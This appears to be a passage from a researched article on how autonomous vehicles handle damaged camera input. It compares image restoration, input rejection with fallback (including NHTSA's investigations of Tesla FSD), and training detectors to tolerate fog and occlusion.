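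1. A small network decides whether something covers part of the image. It was right in 97% of cases.
2. A second network assigns the damage to one of five patterns: scattered specks, a block in the centre, a band from the top, a band from the bottom, or a block somewhere else. It was right in 99% of cases.
3. A third network marks the covered pixels.
4. The pipeline repairs scattered specks with a median filter and solid blocks with Stable Diffusion, guided by an automatic description of the scene. If a clean and aligned reference image exists, it can copy the missing pixels from there instead.
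5. A quality gate decides whether to pass the repaired frame on to the object detector.

For the main test, Choudhry and Das took 500 frames from a large driving dataset and covered 10 to 30% of each with artificial occlusions, using each occlusion pattern on 100 frames. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on the clean frames and treated its 2,295 detections as the correct answers. Recall is the share of these objects that the detector still finds in the damaged or repaired frames. A false detection is one that matches no detection in the clean frame.

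| Treatment of the covered frames | Recall | Objects found | False detections | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.588 | 1,346 | 193 | – |
| Median filter | 0.214 | 488 | 520 | 0.3 ms |
| Telea inpainting | 0.607 | 1,413 | 182 | 8.5 ms |
| LaMa inpainting | 0.667 | 1,528 | 124 | 170 ms |
| Stable Diffusion (400 frames with solid blocks) | 0.339 | 603 | 566 | 8,610 ms |
| Copying from an aligned clean frame | 0.967 | 2,223 | 49 | 0.8 ms |

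LaMa's results give some support to the case for restoration. It recovered about a fifth of the objects that the occlusions had hidden and reduced false detections. In a smaller test, the researchers laid the shapes of 75 real windscreen marks over clean frames. LaMa raised the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of detections that are correct, from 0.700 to 0.836.

Almost half of the objects the detector found in Stable Diffusion's restored images had no counterpart in the clean frame. Stable Diffusion is also far too slow at 8.6 seconds per image, since a car at 50 mph travels 192 m in that time. The median filter was fast, but it blurred details the detector needs.

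Copying from an aligned clean frame gave by far the best recall, at 0.967, but the clean frame in this test was the same picture before the researchers covered it with dirt. Choudhry and Das rightly call the result an upper bound, because the method simply restored the original pixels. With clean frames from other scenes, recall was 0.586, no better than leaving the dirt in the picture. Even small misalignments reduced recall, which fell to 0.802 when they shifted the reference by two pixels, to 0.665 at five and to 0.595 at 20.

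A moving car uses up that margin almost at once. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a parked object 18 m ahead and 2 m to the side appears 1,000 × 2 / 18 = 111 pixels from the centre of the image. One thirtieth of a second later, a car travelling at 50 mph is 0.75 m closer, and the object appears at 116 pixels. A reference one frame old is therefore off by five pixels for this object, but by less than half a pixel for one 60 m away. Dirt stays on the lens, so the last clean view of the covered area gets older with every frame.

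Guo and Song had better results with the last clean frame, which cut the collision rate of planned paths when dirt hid a road user. The results probably differ because the two tests require different levels of precision. A planner can avoid a road user whose position is slightly out of date. Choudhry and Das count a detection only if its box overlaps the box from the clean frame by at least half, so a distant car ten pixels wide fails after a shift of five pixels. Their numbers may therefore understate how useful slightly stale references are.

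### A gate that needs the answer

Without the gate, the pipeline repaired specks with the median filter and blocks with Stable Diffusion, and passed on every result. This lowered the detector's average recall per image from 0.588 on the dirty frames to 0.304.

The gate accepts a repaired frame only if recall is no lower than in the unrepaired frame, there are no more false detections, and the image's structure is sufficiently similar to that of the clean frame. The gate accepted 25.8% of the repaired frames. When it rejected one, the researchers counted the detections from the unrepaired frame instead. Recall was then 0.608, and the share of detections that were correct rose from 0.790 to 0.865.

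Choudhry and Das present this as a guarantee that the pipeline never makes the detector perform worse than it would on the unrepaired frame. The guarantee holds in their test, but it follows directly from the acceptance rule. The gate needs the detector's output on the clean frame to compute recall and false detections, and a vehicle on the road has no clean frame. Choudhry and Das suggest substitutes for road use, such as consistency over time, disagreement with other sensors and the plausibility of detected objects, but leave building and testing them to future work.

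So 0.608 is the best a perfect judge could get out of these repairs, only two percentage points better than doing nothing. This is a poor result for Stable Diffusion and the median filter in particular. With LaMa, the same kind of gate accepted 86% of the frames and recall was 0.664. All the occlusions in the main test were artificial. Real paint, or smeared mud that lets some light through, might be easier or harder to repair.

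### Invented structure in medical images

Medical researchers have studied the problem more closely, because radiologists already use software that turns fast, low-dose or low-resolution scans into clearer pictures. They call a plausible but false structure a hallucination. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, also count the removal of a true structure as a hallucination. In one of their examples, a network that increased the resolution of a CT scan fourfold turned a single loop of bowel into two and added something that resembled a plaque. These errors became apparent only in a comparison with the full-resolution scan.

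*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. To see the difference, suppose a scanner records only the average of two neighbouring points. If their true values are 40 and 60, it records 50.

- If the restorer returns 70 and 70, their average is 70, which contradicts the record. Kim and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination. Software can catch it by averaging the restored points and comparing the result with the measurement.
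- If the restorer returns 60 and 40, their average is 50. The picture is wrong but agrees perfectly with the measurement. This is an extrinsic hallucination, and only the true image or outside knowledge can expose it.

Detail that a model fills in for a fully covered patch is extrinsic, because the camera recorded nothing of the scene behind the mud. An empty road and a road with a pedestrian are equally consistent with the image.

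To measure how well existing methods detect such errors, Kim and colleagues deliberately produced false structures. They degraded 1,450 brain MRI images to resemble scans from cheap low-field machines, then restored each one in three versions: one ordinary, one with intrinsic hallucinations and one with extrinsic ones. Two experts who tried to tell the manipulated images from the ordinary restorations were right 50.5% of the time, no better than chance.

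The researchers then checked whether quality measures give false images worse scores. They report the AUC, the probability that a measure rates a randomly chosen false image as worse than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. PSNR had an AUC of 0.59 for intrinsic hallucinations and 0.51 for extrinsic ones. LPIPS, which compares images through the features of a trained network, had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.50. Both measures average over the whole image, so a small false structure barely changes the score, as with the missing pedestrian.

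Kim and colleagues built a measure called SHAFE that compares the images patch by patch and gives the worst patches most of the weight. It reached 0.76 to 0.82 for intrinsic hallucinations and 0.72 to 0.75 for extrinsic ones. Kc and colleagues also compare small patches, using detail of medium fineness, where they expect most hallucinations to appear. Both methods need the true image, so they can help people choose a restorer before deployment but cannot check its output in service.

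Kim and colleagues trained a detector that works without the true image, using only the restored image and the original measurement. Its AUC was 0.91 for intrinsic hallucinations, 0.77 for extrinsic ones, and 0.73 on the output of three ordinary restoration networks. An AUC of 0.73 is well above chance, but it means the detector would rate a sound image as more suspicious than a hallucinated one in about one comparison out of four. The 0.73 is also uncertain because it depends on human labels. When two experts marked the hallucinated regions in 50 images, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

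### From a false picture to a collision

An object missing from the picture does not always lead to a crash. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* measured how often it does in one kind of traffic situation, where a simulated car had to cross a one-way street while five other vehicles with right of way approached. The researchers changed the list of vehicles that the perception software passes to the control software, which is where a restorer's errors would end up. They did not restore or damage any images.

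They ran 18,356 crossings and injected an error into a little over half of them. The table gives the odds of a collision (the chance of a collision divided by the chance of none) relative to the odds in crossings without injected errors, which were about 0.01.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to none injected |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.20 |
| All vehicles in one region are missing | 4.92 |
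| Detected vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| The data arrives late | 1.81 |
| Over all types of error | 3.09 |

The second row is the case most similar to the covered patch. The software deleted every vehicle within a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide without marking the sector as hidden, so the controller treated it as empty. A car would likewise treat the covered patch as empty road if a restorer painted road over the mud.

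These ratios probably understate the harm in a crossing where the error occurs, because many of the runs counted as faulty contained no error. In half of the settings, the software decided once at the start of a run whether to inject the error, with a probability between 1 and 50%. At the 50% setting, the odds were 8.5 times the baseline. However, the experiment covered a single junction with a simple controller, and the results depended heavily on details. Hiding or inventing the third vehicle in the queue even made collisions rarer. The experiment also did not measure how often a restorer would make such mistakes.

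Removing real vehicles was more dangerous here than adding false ones. This counts against restorers biased toward typical scenes, because the objects they leave out tend to be hazards. But false vehicles also more than doubled the odds, so a restorer that adds too many objects is not safe either.

### Restored frames as candidates

Supporters of restoration have a good reply to much of this, which is that the system can also give the planner a mask, a map of the pixels that the camera did not see. The hidden pedestrian is dangerous only if the planner treats the filled-in area as a real view, and the mask can prevent that. Providing the mask takes little extra work, since an inpainter needs one anyway to know where to fill. In the tests of Choudhry and Das, the marked area and the true one overlapped by more than 88% for solid blocks and by 82% for scattered specks.

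The mask should come from detecting the dirt, not from the restorer's own uncertainty. One way to estimate that uncertainty is to run a generative model several times and distrust the areas where its fillings differ. *Perfecting Depth* (2025) uses such variation to find unreliable regions in depth-sensor data, and *FixAnything* (2026) tried it on a model that cleans up computer-rendered views of real places. With five runs per image, the areas that varied least were much more accurate than those that varied most (25.7 against 14.4 dB). But ground and sky were among the areas that varied little, while buildings varied a lot. In the mud example, all five fillings would show empty road in 99.5% of cases, whether or not somebody was standing there.

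Using a mask can leave the perception model unchanged, but it requires a planner that treats the masked area as unknown. For example, the planner could choose a speed at which the car could still stop if someone stepped out of that area. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) takes a step toward this by mapping how familiar each region of an image is to the perception model, for use in planning a robot's route. Carmakers would have to check the changed planner again, losing some of the saved work that made restoration attractive.

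The filling can still be of some use under this rule. A detector may work better on the visible parts of an image when there is no black block in the middle, and lane markings that continue on both sides of a small patch very probably continue behind it. A cautious system could also slow down when an object appears in the restored area, but never treat an empty restored area as a reason to keep going. With Stable Diffusion, this would cause a lot of needless braking, since there were 566 false detections in 400 frames, but with LaMa the number of false detections fell.

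Choudhry and Das take a similar view of their own pipeline, describing a restored frame as a candidate input. If confidence in it is low, the car should rely on its other sensors, drive more cautiously or stop. Independent data is the best check on a candidate. If the restored image shows an empty lane and the radar reports something 18.5 m ahead, the car should trust the radar, because the filled-in patch contains no evidence about that spot. A car with only one camera can check the patch only against its own earlier frames. Restoration is attractive for such a car mainly because it needs no second sensor, but once the last clean view is out of date, the car can only treat the patch as unseen and slow down.

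## The case for rejecting the input and falling back

Slowing down because part of the image is missing is already a mild form of rejection, and there is a good argument for treating most badly damaged inputs the same way. A substituted distance of 18.5 m or a restored picture of an empty lane can be wrong, and the planner may then act on it. Discarding the reading and slowing down avoids that risk.

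Rejecting an input doesn't require finding its true value, so the system can respond the same way to fog, mud, a cracked lens or a sticker, even if the software can't tell them apart.

Falling back is also easier to test than input correction, because a car has only a handful of fallbacks, while nobody can test every possible corrupted image. Before they sell the first car, engineers can test a controlled stop from every speed, on wet and dry roads, with each sensor switched off in turn. But this testing doesn't help if the system doesn't notice that its input is bad.

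### Detecting a bad input

When available, the residual is the most trustworthy evidence of a bad input because it relies on a source outside the damaged sensor. Often there is no such source, because the camera is the only sensor that can detect the relevant information.

An out-of-distribution score measures how far an input lies from the model's training data, and computing it requires only the input and a record of that data. Suppose the training images have an average contrast of 60, with a standard deviation of 8. A foggy image with a contrast of 25 is (60 − 25) / 8 = 4.4 standard deviations away, so a detector with a limit of 3 would reject it. Real detectors use hundreds of such features, often taken from inside the network.

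Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones lead to errors. A model may handle an odd pink sunset well and then miss a pedestrian on an ordinary afternoon. They therefore want researchers to judge a detector by how well it catches wrong outputs, whatever the input looked like. One of their examples is a dog crossing the road in front of a model whose list of classes has no dogs. The image is sharp and the camera is working, but the model has no correct answer to give, so the system can handle this case by rejecting the input but not by correcting it.

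Model confidence is the easiest evidence to obtain, since a classifier produces it anyway. However, Hein and colleagues proved that networks can assign almost full confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data. No kind of score can be trusted to reliably detect inputs with deliberately computed perturbations, because detecting them is provably almost as hard as classifying them correctly.

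### Where to draw the line

Whatever the score, somebody has to choose the limit. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the best choice for machines that read printed characters, in papers of 1957 and 1970. Let a wrong answer cost E, a rejection cost R and a right answer nothing. If the most likely class has probability p, answering costs (1 − p) × E on average. Chow's rule is to reject when this is more than R, which means when

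p < 1 − R / E.

Suppose a classifier decides whether the lane ahead is clear, and a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as a rejection. The system should reject the input when p, the probability that its answer is correct, is below 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. At p = 0.97, the expected loss is 0.03 × 100 = 3 for answering and 1 for rejecting, so the system should reject. At p = 0.995, the expected loss for answering falls to 0.5, so it should answer.

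On the road, overlooking an obstacle is worse than braking hard for an imaginary one. Suppose the first error has a harm score of 1,000, the second 5, and slowing down as a precaution 1. If q is the probability of an obstacle, the expected harm is 1,000 × q for carrying on, 5 × (1 − q) for braking hard, and 1 for slowing down. The car should then carry on only when q is below 0.001, brake hard when q is above 0.8, and slow down in between.

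Researchers call this approach selective classification. A classifier's coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and lower coverage usually means fewer errors. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 900 have a confidence of 0.999, 60 have 0.98, 30 have 0.90 and 10 have 0.60, and that these confidences are accurate. The table gives the expected errors for four limits, and the total cost when a rejection costs 1.

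| Answer if p is at least | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total cost if E = 100 | Total cost if E = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 9.1 | 0.91% | 910 | 182 |
| 0.70 | 99% | 5.1 | 0.52% | 520 | 112 |
| 0.95 | 96% | 2.1 | 0.22% | 250 | 82 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.10% | 190 | 118 |

The first ten rejections prevent four errors, while the last 60 prevent little more than one. Those last 60 are worthwhile if an error is 100 times as bad as a rejection, but not if it is only 20 times as bad. A hospital can tolerate many rejections when each one only means that a radiologist looks at the scan. Each rejection is a more serious problem for a car on a motorway.

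All of this assumes that p is accurate. If the model gave the ten hardest images a confidence of 0.999 instead of 0.60, they would pass the limit of 0.99, and the error rate among the answers would rise from 0.10% to 0.54%. The usual remedy, calibration, adjusts confidences until they match how often the model is right. Here it would lower the score of all 910 top images to about 0.995, so the ten hardest would still have the same score as the other 900. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) concludes more generally that calibration alone cannot fix a score that ranks inputs in the wrong order.

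Rabanser's own method is meant to produce a better order. It keeps copies of the network from several stages of its training and uses their combined predictions to decide when to abstain, on the idea that a reliable answer should have settled early in training. It doesn't require changing the network or training several separate ones. But Rabanser also showed that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny people service while the model's accuracy stays high. A system that someone may want to manipulate therefore shouldn't reject inputs based on the model's confidence alone.

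### Eleven false alarms an hour

A camera that takes 30 frames a second delivers 108,000 frames an hour. If the detector wrongly rejects 0.01% of healthy frames, it raises about 11 false alarms an hour. If serious corruption occurs once in 100 hours of driving, there would be more than 1,000 false alarms for every real one, and most drivers would stop paying attention long before the real one came.

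The standard way to reduce false alarms is to fall back only after several rejected frames in a row. False rejections tend to cluster, however, because a low sun or a hard shadow lasts for many frames. If they hit frames at random, requiring two in a row would reduce the alarms to about one in 900 hours. If each false rejection instead has an even chance of continuing into the next frame, the same rejected frames form 5.4 episodes an hour, and requiring two in a row still leaves 2.7 alarms an hour. Reducing that to one alarm in 95 hours requires ten in a row.

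Ten frames add only 0.3 seconds of delay, in which a car at 50 mph travels 6.7 m. The bigger drawback is lower sensitivity. If the detector has a 90% chance of recognising each corrupted frame, independently, it needs 19 frames on average to flag ten in a row, which takes 0.6 seconds. At 50%, it needs about 2,000 frames, which takes more than a minute. A looser rule, such as seven bad frames out of the last ten, tolerates missed frames better but lets more false alarms through.

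An investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, provides some evidence on the harm of needless slowing. For more than four years, NHTSA investigated "phantom braking" in 695,000 Teslas. Drivers who complained typically said the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with nothing ahead. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records about 25,900 reported incidents, no known collisions, and the agency's decision to close the case in June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low.

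Nothing indicates that these cars had rejected an input, but a needless fallback would feel much the same to the driver. The result mildly supports rejection because it suggests that R is small when the fallback only slows the car briefly. However, the drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and a driverless car would have to end the false alarm by itself.

### From slowing down to stopping

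The mildest fallback is to slow the car enough that it can stop within the distance at which its sensors can still detect obstacles. If the system takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s², the car can travel at up to 18 m/s (40 mph) when that distance is 50 m, and 10.8 m/s (24 mph) when it is 20 m. A false alarm does little harm because the car keeps moving and slows only as much as the apparent damage requires.

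A system can also switch to a simpler function that has its own sensor. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, an independent emergency brake of this kind prevented every accident. Or the system can hand control to a person, which works only if that person is awake, paying attention and able to react in time.

The most drastic fallback for an automated car is what SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, calls a minimal risk condition. The car is stopped and stable, which lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Some systems rely on a human driver to stop the car, while a driverless car must do so on its own. Depending on the car and the road, it may stop in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space.

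Even this fallback needs sensor data, because the car has to stay in its lane while it brakes. From 50 mph, braking at 4 m/s² takes 5.6 seconds and 63 m. A car that rejected every input at once would have to steer using only earlier data. The fallback therefore needs some redundancy of its own, though less than correction does, because staying in a lane for 63 m is easier than driving on for an hour.

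A stopped car can also cause harm. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two deadly US crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so it is not publicly known whether a fallback caused them.

### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. The article leaves providers free to correct, reject or tolerate damaged or manipulated inputs. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not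 apply Article 15 directly to cars and aircraft, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules under vehicle and aviation law.

For cars, the more specific guidance is in voluntary standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, so it does not cover a camera that works properly but is facing the sun. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. A manufacturer that follows it looks for the conditions that trigger such hazards, then improves the system, restricts where and when it operates, or has it hand over to the driver. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. Under it, the manufacturer sets safety requirements for the AI system, argues from evidence that the system meets them, and monitors it in service. None of these standards limits how many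 bad inputs a detector may miss or how many false alarms it may raise.

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver attends to something else, is closer to a rule about rejection. These systems must detect conditions that shorten the range of their sensors and compensate for them, for instance by not starting, slowing down or returning control to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car stops itself. It normally begins this manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the request, but may begin at once after a severe failure, and is meant to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 50 mph, the car travels 224 m in ten seconds, some of it using input that the system has just classed as poor.

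The United States does not apply the UN regulations or approve driver-assistance systems before sale. NHTSA investigates suspected defects afterwards and can press for a recall.

### The Tesla investigation

Two minor crashes in car parks show that a system can't reject a bad input it fails to detect. Tesla's Smart Summon lets an owner call the car over a short distance with a phone. The car moves slowly enough that stopping is an excellent fallback. But in both crashes, described in NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), snow partly or completely covered the front cameras, the software did not detect the blockage, and the car drove into a parked vehicle. The owners could see the obstructed picture on their phones but didn't stop the car either. In January 2025 Tesla released updates to detect blocked cameras and to miss fewer cases of snow and condensation.

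The larger investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only system that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. This software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, is a form of input rejection in which the driver is the fallback.

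NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), about 2.4 million vehicles had the system. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall. The investigation then covered 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, and six more incidents awaited analysis.

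The main finding of NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) is that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In further crashes revealed by Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In fog with 50 m of visibility, the software has to react to the fog itself, because an alert that waits for an obstacle to appear comes much too late. With the 2.5-second reaction time that Chen and colleagues assume, a car at 50 mph travels 56 m before the driver brakes and another 42 m while braking at 6 m/s². The driver therefore needs 98 m to stop for a stationary obstacle.

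Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version, and in March 2026 it did not know when the update had gone out or which cars had it. Tesla has stated publicly that a new technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates degradation caused by glare.

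Tesla's case for cameras alone comes from its chief executive, Elon Musk. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk conceded that high-resolution radar would help but said that no suitable one existed and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla on this point, says such radars have been available for years. Musk's argument has some merit, because a noisy second sensor does raise false alarms. But removing the radar also removed the residual that would have been most useful in fog, and left the software to judge the cameras largely from their own images. Needless braking also continued without the radar. In the phantom-braking case, NHTSA found that some of Tesla's complaint and field data matched the timing of the switch to cameras alone.

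NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, concerns the same trade-off. It asks how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility, to alert the driver and to disengage, and it requests the detector's limits and its counts of correct and false detections. It also asks about changes that Tesla made to reduce false alarms and the braking they caused, and whether those changes left more real cases undetected. Another question is about a change in 2024, when Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes each false alarm less annoying, which in Chow's terms lowers R, but it also makes a real alarm easier to overlook when the driver's attention is the only fallback.

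The nine crashes can't be used to estimate how often the detector works, because crashes prevented by a timely warning aren't reported. Nine may also be an undercount, since Tesla said gaps in its data kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently. NHTSA has asked for the number of miles driven with FSD, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Some of the evidence may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of one earlier answer.

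Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 questions were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on false alarms, the individual crashes and an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". As of early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

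## The case for leaving the input alone and training the model to cope

Slowing sharply or handing back control is a suitable fallback for rare conditions, but a car that did so whenever it was in fog would be of little use in a region with fifty foggy mornings a year. The car would also have to detect the fog first, which Tesla's software failed to do in crashes that NHTSA reviewed. A model trained to tolerate fog avoids both problems by working from the foggy image itself.

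Supporters of this approach argue that a separate correction step can easily remove evidence about the scene but can't add any. A model trained on damaged data learns which evidence survives the damage.

### What fog leaves in the image

The standard formula for fog in a photograph is

foggy brightness = t × clear brightness + (1 − t) × A.

Here A is the brightness of the fog, and t = e^(−βd) is the share of light that gets through, which falls as the distance d or the fog density β increases. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 60, the road behind it 120 and the fog 200, and t is 0.1. The coat then appears as 186 and the road as 192, so the difference between them shrinks from 60 to 6.

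A dehazer can reverse the formula by subtracting 180 and dividing by 0.1, which gives 60 and 120 again. But if the camera's noise is 3 brightness levels, the division also raises the noise to 30, so the pedestrian still stands out by only twice the noise. The dehazed picture looks better to a person but contains no more evidence of the pedestrian, and if the dehazer also smooths out the noise, it may remove the coat too.

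The general rule is the data processing inequality. If y is the truth (pedestrian or no pedestrian), x is the image, and z is anything computed from x alone, then I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y), where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A trained restorer brings in knowledge from its training images, but a detector trained on enough foggy images can learn the same things.

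How many images are enough is the weak point of this argument. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, proved that the best possible classifier for two classes never gains from processing, while a good classifier trained on a limited number of examples can. Their classifier averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new input to the nearer average. With n examples per class and d numbers per example, its error rate is approximately

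Q(√S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/n + d/(4Sn²))),

where S measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise, and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The processing halves d from 2,000 to 1,000 without losing anything that separates the classes. For S = 2.25, the formula gives these error rates:

| Training examples in total | Raw data | Processed data |
|---|---|---|
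| 1,000 | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern when they put a trained denoiser in front of an image classifier. The benefit first grew and then shrank as the number of training images increased. In all these cases the classifier had been trained on the same kind of noise it was tested on. For a classifier trained only on clean images, they consider the benefit of restoration obvious, since it brings the input closer to the training images.

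### When cleaning makes things worse

Small restoration errors can grow inside the detector. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) measured how much a network amplifies a small change in its input. The factor was between 1 and 3.5 for a dehazer and nearly ten times as high for an object detector. In a chain, the worst-case factors multiply, so a dehazer with a factor of 2 in front of a detector with a factor of 20 can amplify a change 40 times. Slightly varying the haze density shifted almost half of the detector's internal features.

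The clearest evidence of harm comes from speech recognition, which hospitals use to write up consultations. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) added hospital noise, short bursts of sound and white noise, each at three strengths, to 500 recordings of mock consultations. Four speech recognisers transcribed every recording with and without a denoiser.

The denoiser increased errors in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, including on recordings without added noise. With loud background noise, the word error rate of Whisper, a recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio, rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. The largest increase was 46.6 percentage points. Chondhekar and colleagues suggest that the denoiser removes sounds that the recognisers need.

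They tested only one denoiser, which its developers had trained to make speech sound better to people. But *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) reports the same kind of result for SAM-Audio, a newer and much more general model. SAM-Audio reduced the noise in Bengali and English recordings, but Whisper transcribed the cleaned versions less accurately than the noisy originals.

### How to train for tolerance

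The basic method is to damage clean training examples and keep their labels. A developer can use the formula above to add fog to a street photograph, and the label stays correct because the pedestrian is still in the same place. Training on many such examples teaches the detector to recognize a person who differs from the background by only 6 brightness levels.

Adversarial training applies the idea to attacks. For each training image x with label y, the software searches for the small change δ that increases the model's error the most, then trains the model on the changed image. In symbols, it looks for the settings θ that minimise the average of

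max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where ε limits the size of the change, for example to 8 brightness levels per pixel. The usual search, projected gradient descent, takes several small steps that raise the error and trims the change back to the limit after each one. With ten steps per image, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation.

The model learns to tolerate changes of the kind and size that the search covers. A sticker that turns a few hundred pixels from black to white is far outside a limit of 8 levels. The benefit doesn't necessarily extend to weather either. Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered mean average precision (mAP) on real hazy photographs from 49.3 to 40.8. This score runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. The comparison did not include attacks, so it doesn't measure how much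 adversarial training helps against them.

Detectors that combine several sensors can learn to work without one of them. During training, developers blank out the camera or lidar data in some examples and degrade it in others, so the network can't depend on either sensor alone. MoME, a detector of this type, has separate branches for camera data, lidar data and both together, and chooses one for each possible object.

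The difference is large when the lidar fails completely. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) lists results on nuScenes, a large driving dataset. Without lidar, MoME's score fell from 71.2 to 42.4. TransFusion, which uses lidar to decide where to look in the camera image, fell from 66.9 to zero, even though its cameras still worked.

### Fog training against dehazing

*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026) compared tolerance and restoration directly. The task was to spot small drones against the sky, as an aircraft must to avoid them. The researchers added synthetic fog at five densities to 5,834 photographs and trained detectors of three sizes on image sets that were 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100% foggy. They tested each detector on clear images, foggy images and foggy images restored by DehazeFormer,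 the best of four dehazers in a preliminary test.

Dehazing consistently helped detectors trained only on clear images but did not fully restore their clear-weather performance. Detectors whose training included fog performed similarly on foggy and dehazed images, and sometimes slightly better on the foggy ones.

The researchers also used the detectors to track drones from frame to frame in video. They scored the tracking as one minus the ratio of errors (missed drones, false detections and mix-ups) to the number of drones to find. The next table gives the average scores for one of the two trackers over four videos and the three detector sizes.

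| Training images | Clear video | Medium fog | Medium fog, dehazed | Densest fog | Densest fog, dehazed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clear | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Half foggy | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| All foggy | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

In the densest fog, training with fog helped more than dehazing did, and adding dehazing to that training brought no further benefit on average. In medium fog, adding dehazing still helped a little. The effect of dehazing varied widely around these averages. On one video in the densest fog, it lowered the score of a detector trained with fog in half its images from 0.58 to 0.11, but raised the score of a larger detector trained only on foggy images from 0.18 to 0.71. With only four videos, the small differences in the table mean little. All the fog was also synthetic, and the detectors trained on the same kind of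 fog used in the test.

A larger comparison uses HazyDet, a set of hazy aerial photographs with 383,000 labelled objects. In *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used six dehazers to process images for the same type of detector. They trained the detector once on clear images and once on each dehazer's output. The table gives the mAP.

| Dehazer | Trained on clear images | Trained on dehazed images |
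|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 68.0 |
| PSMB-Net | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| DehazeFormer | 61.6 | 68.6 |
| DCIL | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| ASTA | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| LFD-Net | 51.9 | 63.5 |
| SpA-GAN | 47.3 | 63.1 |

The 68.0 in the top row presumably belongs to a detector trained on the hazy images. For the detector trained on clear images, scores varied by up to 17.7 points depending on the dehazer, and three of the six dehazers gave lower scores than using none. After matched training, scores varied by 5.8 points, and the best dehazer improved on the score for untouched images by only 0.9. *HazyDet* (2024), which introduced the dataset, likewise found that putting a dehazer in front of a detector trained on clear images never matched training the detector on hazy images.

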